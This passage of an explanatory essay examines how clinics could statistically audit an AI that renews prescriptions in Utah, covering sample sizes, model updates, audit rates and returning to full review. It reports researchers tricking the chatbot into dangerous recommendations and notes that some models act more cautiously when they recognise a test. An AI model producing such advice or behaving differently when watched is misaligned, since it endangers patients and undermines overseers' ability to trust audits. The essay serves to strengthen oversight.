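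A weak correlation among many cases can reduce the effective sample size as much as a strong correlation among a few. If two doctors label 125 renewals each, and each has her own idea of what counts as a failure, verdicts from the same doctor might have a correlation of 0.02 with each other. The design effect is then 1 + 124 × 0.02 = 3.48, and the 250 verdicts are worth about 72 independent ones. If ten doctors label 25 each, with the same correlation, the 250 verdicts are worth about 169.

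### New patients

The failure rate can rise even if nobody touches the software. Say the AI fails on 0.2% of simple requests and 4% of complicated ones. In the first months, when 5% of requests are complicated, the overall rate is

0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 4% = 0.39%.

A year later, word has spread to people who take many drugs and have no regular doctor, and 30% of requests are complicated. The rate is now 1.34%, above the 1% limit, although the risk for each kind of patient has not changed.

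The clinics can prepare for this by recording which requests are complicated and calculating the failure rate for several possible mixes of patients. But only about 15 of the first 299 cases would be complicated, so the clinics will have few labelled cases from the patients who matter most later.

### Should an update reset the count?

A labelled case is evidence about the version of the AI that decided it. Developers now release new versions of language models every few months. At Doctronic's apparent pace of fewer than 36 new patients a month, reaching 299 cases would take more than eight months. A company that had to restart its count after every update might never finish.

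Doctronic's contract provides for changes to the system. The plan includes regular updates to its clinical guidelines and safety settings, and the state can approve changes to the plan in writing. But the contract doesn't specify whether the company needs this approval to switch to a new model.

The FDA has a more developed approach for medical devices. In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what risks they bring. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as they pass the planned tests and the device keeps its intended use. The manufacturer can't redesign the tests after seeing the results. Other significant changes still need a new application.

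The direction of a change also matters. If engineers only add reasons to refer patients to a doctor, the new version approves nothing that the old one would have refused, so it can't send out more wrong renewals. Utah made this kind of change when it removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets, from Doctronic's list. Doctronic plans to make its AI less cautious, however, and the old count is no evidence about requests that only the new version approves. Doctors should keep reading those requests until they have a separate count for them.

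For changes that could go either way, the clinics can run both versions on the same live requests while patients receive only the old version's decisions. The new version can be wrong where the old one was right only if the two disagree, so

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of requests on which they disagree.

Software can compare the old and new versions' decisions without a doctor's help. If the versions agree on all of 1,000 requests, the clinics can be 95% confident that the failure rate has risen by no more than 0.3 percentage points. If they disagree on four, the limit is 0.9 points, and doctors can read those four to see which version was right. The comparison works less well for an AI that interviews patients, as Doctronic's does, because the new version may ask different questions and get different answers.

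The case for restarting the count of labelled cases from zero is strongest when the underlying model is replaced, because engineers can't list everything that has changed. A company that rents its model may not choose when this happens, since the developer can retire the old one.

### People who look for weak spots

Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reports that the security firm Mindgard easily got Doctronic's AI to produce false medical information and dangerous recommendations. Mindgard said it warned Doctronic in January and that the flaws remained after Doctronic twice closed Mindgard's report. The researchers tested Doctronic's public chatbot, not the Utah pilot. Doctronic's co-founder, Matt Pavelle, replied that the pilot has strict eligibility rules and that the company excludes controlled drugs regardless of what appears in a conversation. The test therefore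 doesn't show that anyone could obtain a dangerous renewal in Utah.

A count of ordinary patients would miss failures caused by people trying to deceive the AI. If one request in 10,000 is an attempt to deceive it, and half of these succeed, they add only 0.005 percentage points to the failure rate. If a successful trick then spreads online until one request in 100 uses it, and it still works half the time, it adds half a percentage point. Reviewers can't tell from past requests how many people will try to deceive the AI later.

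The clinics therefore need testers who attack the system, in addition to the count. Utah asks for something similar before it signs an agreement. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, applicants give the office a demonstration version to attack and, if the product uses generative AI, a list of the attacks they have tried themselves.

Patients can mislead an AI without technical skill. A patient who has learned that mentioning dizziness leads to a referral can leave it out next time. People do this with doctors too, but an AI that asks everyone the same questions is easier to predict.

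The AI may also behave differently during a test. Researchers have found that some language models can recognise artificial test cases and respond to them more cautiously. Utah's pilots partly avoid this problem because doctors label real requests. Even so, the clinics should keep the AI's instructions the same before and after release. If the instructions mention that a doctor will check every renewal, the AI may handle doubtful requests differently once that line is removed. For the same reason, the AI should have no way to tell which renewals are in the audit sample.

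### Outcomes that nobody sees

After release, the clinics get a doctor's verdict only on the audited cases and those that someone complains about. A random audit still gives a fair estimate of the failure rate, but complaints don't, because patients can complain only about mistakes they notice.

Some outcomes are missing even under full review. If a doctor stops a renewal, nobody finds out whether the tablets would have harmed the patient. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because people's decisions determine which outcomes are observed. If the AI approves 1,000 renewals, doctors stop 50 of them, and five of the other 950 patients come to harm, then between five and 55 patients would have been harmed without the doctors, a rate of 0.5% to 5.5%. If doctors stop only five renewals and five of the other 995 patients come to harm, the range is 0.5% to 1%.

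In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether arrested people must deposit money before release. A scoring system recommends a decision based on each person's age and criminal history. The researchers analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases, in which they had randomised whether the judge saw the recommendation.

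Nobody can observe what people who had to pay bail would have done if the judge had released them without it. But because chance determined whether the judge saw the recommendation, the groups with and without it should contain about the same share of harmless people, meaning those who would not commit a crime if released. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and the judge releases 600 harmless people without bail when deciding alone and 620 with the recommendation. The recommendation has then spared 20 people needless bail, even though nobody knows how many harmless people there were in total.

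The recommendations didn't significantly improve the judge's decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only a range of possible results for the scoring system acting alone, because it decided no cases by itself in the experiment. The range was still narrow enough to show that the system would have imposed needless bail more often than the judge did. Differences in the share of people wrongly released were mostly too small or uncertain to interpret. If needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a wrongful release, the results favour the judge. At lower ratios the results are inconclusive, and they didn't favour the system alone at any ratio the researchers tried. These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases.

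The clinics could run the same kind of experiment while doctors still read every renewal. It would show whether the AI's advice improves doctors' decisions. But ending review depends on how well the AI performs without doctors, and the clinics could again estimate that only within a range. The range is narrowest when doctors and the AI rarely disagree. A panel with the patients' full records could narrow it further by judging the renewals that doctors stopped, though its judgments would still be opinions about what might have happened.

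### How much to audit

A 5% audit catches one failure in 20 on average, as under Dodge's plan. If the failure rate rises to 2% after release, doctors will see the first failure after 1,000 renewals on average, by which time the AI will have failed about 20 times. One time in 20, they won't see a failure until after about 3,000 renewals or more, by which time the AI will have failed at least 60 times or so.

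| Share of renewals audited | Average renewals before doctors see a failure | Average failures by then | Renewals needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,000 | 100 | 14,978 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 20 | 2,995 |
| 10% | 500 | 10 | 1,497 |
| 20% | 250 | 5 | 748 |
| 50% | 100 | 2 | 299 |

The average number of failures by the time doctors see one is one divided by the audited share, so officials can choose the share by deciding how many failures they will accept. If they will accept no more than about five wrong renewals of a blood thinner, they need to audit 20%. For a skin cream, they might accept 50 and audit 2%. Doctronic's contract sets the sample at 5–10% for every drug, which implies an average of 10 to 20 failures. For the pilots that start new treatments, the state requires at least 10%.

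If doctors audit 50 renewals a month and the AI's failure rate is 2%, they find a failure about once a month, whether the AI handles 1,000 renewals a month or 100,000. But with 100,000 renewals, about 2,000 patients would have had a wrong renewal by then, so a company that large needs to audit a minimum percentage. A small clinic needs a minimum number of audits instead, because auditing 5% of 100 renewals a month means reading only five, and the first failure would take about ten months to appear.

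There is no accepted standard for how often to monitor an AI's decisions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology treats the question as unresolved, according to Insurance Thought Leadership. The article suggests starting with a rate of checking that reflects the risk and checking more when something changes, such as the model or the kind of customer. The clinics could audit half of all renewals in the month after an update, then return to 5% if doctors find nothing unusual.

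These figures also hold only if doctors recognise every failure they read. If they miss half, the average wait doubles to 2,000 renewals and 40 failures.

### Going back to full review

One failure in the audit sample is a poor reason to bring back full review. If the AI fails on 0.5% of renewals and the clinics tolerate 1%, an audit of 50 renewals a month will still find a failure about every four months. The clinics could instead wait for two failures among the 100 renewals audited over two months. This would happen in about 9% of two-month periods if the AI's failure rate were 0.5%, and in about 60% if it were 2%. Clinics that want faster detection have to audit more renewals or accept more false alarms.

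Some warning signs can be detected without labelled cases. Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of its early cases. If that figure rose to 78% in a month with 1,000 requests, the change would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The AI might have started recommending renewal too readily, or the new patients might have simpler needs, so it would be sensible to audit more cases for a few weeks to find out.

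Serious harm calls for a faster response. In Utah's pilots that start new treatments, the service immediately returns to full review by doctors after a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The company must also report the incident to the state within 24 hours. In *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, the office now asks health-care applicants how they would return to an earlier phase if results worsened or patients were harmed.

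An automatic return to full review works only if enough doctors are available. At five minutes per renewal, auditing 50 a month takes about four hours, while reading all 1,000 takes 83. A clinic that has reassigned its reviewers can't find doctors to cover the other 79 hours at short notice. Every AI renewal in Utah goes out under a licensed doctor's name, but that doctor may not have time to read them all. Clinics could arrange cover in advance, or decide that the AI will stop renewing the riskiest drugs until doctors catch up. Patients on those drugs would have to wait, so clinics might give a short emergency supply to those about to run out.

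The remaining reviewers may also be out of practice. If the AI fails on 0.5% of renewals, a doctor who audits 50 a month sees a real failure about three times a year. Planted errors would give her more practice. The clinics could also send a random 2% of requests, or 20 a month, to doctors who decide without the AI. Those patients would wait longer, but the doctors would keep doing the whole task, and the clinics would have current human decisions to compare with the AI's.
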